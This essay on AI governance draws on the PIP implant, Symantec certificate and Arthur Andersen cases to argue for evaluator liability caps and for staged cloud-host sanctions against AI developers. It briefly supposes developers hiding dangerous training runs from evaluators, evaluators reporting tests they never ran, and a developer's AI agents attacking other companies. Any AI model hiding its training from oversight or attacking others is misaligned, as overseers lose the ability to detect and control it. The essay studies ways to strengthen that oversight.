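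TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and did not examine the implants or PIP's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. It left the conditions for compensation to national law. Schmitt lost her case in Germany's highest civil court that year, but the same court ruled in 2020 that patients could in principle hold a certifier liable. French courts disagreed with one another. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and another appeal court,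 in Paris, found it negligent in 2021.

An AI developer could deceive an evaluator in much the same way, by showing it carefully trained models and hiding the rest. The equivalent of PIP's invoices would be the chip supplier's sales records and the cloud host's bills. A certifier that had never checked these against what the developer told it would have a weak defence, because the check takes little work.

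Edelman argues that a certifier gains in the short run from wrongly approving a company, because it earns a fee when it approves and may earn nothing when it refuses. He suggests that certifiers could be held liable for their worst mistakes when they fail to take reasonable care.

The main objection is that certifiers would leave the market. In 1931, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to let a lender sue accountants for negligently approving a borrower's accounts. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

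This fear is reasonable for AI evaluators. If an evaluator has an income of $20 million a year and a 1 per cent chance each year that a court will make it pay for a $1 billion accident, its expected cost is $10 million a year, half its income. Insurers might refuse to cover it. Unlimited liability wouldn't help the victims much either, since an evaluator of that size could pay only a small part of the damages.

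Capping the evaluator's liability at $50 million would reduce its expected cost to $500,000 a year, which it could probably insure. Germany already caps auditors' liability for ordinary negligence at €16 million per audit of a listed company. The developer should remain fully liable for the rest, because it caused the harm and usually has far more money.

Europe's experience since the PIP scandal shows that stricter rules can also leave too few certifiers. Medical device certifiers must now make surprise visits and meet much tougher entry requirements. Only 36 had qualified under the new rules by January 2023, when the European Commission proposed postponing the deadlines so that manufacturers would not have to withdraw products. The entry requirements probably contributed more to this shortage than the fear of lawsuits, but an AI authority could cause the same shortage if it introduced strict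 licences and unlimited liability together.

### How browser makers dropped Symantec

Withdrawing trust from a large certifier can be slow, because its clients need to find a replacement. A secure website has a digital certificate, which a company called a certificate authority issues to confirm who controls the site's address. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust. In 2017, Symantec was one of the largest authorities, and Google cited figures showing that Symantec's certificates accounted for 42 per cent of Firefox's certificate checks.

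In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found public log entries for certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google, which makes the Chrome browser, had already caught Symantec issuing unauthorised certificates in 2015. In March 2017, Google concluded that Symantec had not properly supervised partners that issued certificates on its behalf, and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec said that only 127 were faulty and that Google was exaggerating.

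No regulator made the decision. Google proposed removing Symantec's certificates on a public mailing list, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, held its own public discussion and chose a similar timetable:

1. In December 2017, DigiCert, a competitor that had bought Symantec's certificate business, took over issuing new certificates to its customers.
2. In April 2018, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec certificates from before June 2016.
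3. In October 2018, Chrome stopped trusting the rest. Mozilla postponed this step until December, because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular sites had not switched.

The process took almost 19 months from Google's first proposal. Website owners had warnings, fixed dates and a working replacement, so most visitors probably noticed nothing. The delay also meant that people kept relying on doubtful certificates.

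Browser makers can act much faster in an emergency. In 2011, they removed DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, within days of learning that an attacker had used it to create false certificates, including one for spying on Gmail users in Iran. That failure was much more serious than Symantec's, but removing DigiNotar would also break fewer websites because it was small.

The browser makers could be strict with Symantec because it was not paying them, the main evidence was public, and they could enforce their decision with a software update. Google had a conflict of interest, since it had just started its own certificate authority, but Mozilla's separate decision made this less worrying.

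### Asking a host to cut off a leading developer

A cloud host would find it much harder to act against a leading AI developer than against a less important client, because the developer may account for a large part of the host's future revenue. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021 with about a day's notice. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, seven weeks after The Guardian reported that Israel's military was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft found evidence supporting the report in its own business records, without reading the customer's data. Both decisions followed public pressure, and neither client was nearly as important to its host as OpenAI is to Microsoft.

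Cutting off a leading developer completely would also harm its customers. A website can replace its certificate in minutes, but a hospital that has built software around one AI model may need months to test another. If an authority discovered that a developer had hidden a dangerous training run, it could ask the host to act in stages:

1. The host supplies no more chips and blocks new training runs above a set size, while existing models continue to serve customers.
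2. It reduces the developer's chips to the number needed to serve those customers.
3. It announces a date when it will stop running the dangerous model, so that customers can move.
4. It suspends the whole account immediately only in an emergency, such as an attack by the developer's agents on other companies.

The first stage is difficult to enforce because hosts cannot always distinguish training from ordinary use. An evaluator inside the developer could help, and a strict limit on chips would at least slow any hidden training. The developer could also move to another host, so the authority would have to instruct all the large hosts at once. A common legal order would protect hosts from claims that they had broken their contracts or conspired against a competitor.

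A host with a financial stake in the developer would probably wait for such an order. The authority should therefore make the decision itself and publish the conditions for each stage in advance. This sanction would still not work against a developer with enough data centres of its own, such as Google, so the authority would need direct legal power over developers like this.

### When an evaluator loses its rating

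If only three evaluators can test for biological-weapons risks, punishing one can also hurt developers that have done nothing wrong. Suppose the authority discovers that one of the three has reported tests it never ran, and cancels all that evaluator's reports. Its six clients lose their certificates at once. If the other two evaluators can each take on one extra client every three months, replacing all six reports will take nine months.

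Something similar happened in American accounting in 2002, when prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, the auditor of more than 2,000 public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission temporarily let Andersen's clients file unaudited accounts, provided they filed audited ones later. Most soon found a new auditor because four other large firms remained.

Three years later, one of those four, KPMG, admitted to helping wealthy clients evade taxes. Prosecutors agreed to defer its prosecution in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three large accounting firms. An AI evaluator in such a small market might reasonably expect similar leniency.

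The authority could make its threat more believable by following the Symantec timetable. It would reject new reports from the evaluator immediately, but mark the existing ones as doubtful and replace them in order of risk. Developers could keep their current models in use while they waited, but would need a new assessment before releasing a more capable one. Honest staff at the suspended evaluator could keep working under another firm's supervision. The authority would also need spare evaluation capacity, perhaps at a government institute, so that it could remove an evaluator that deserved it.
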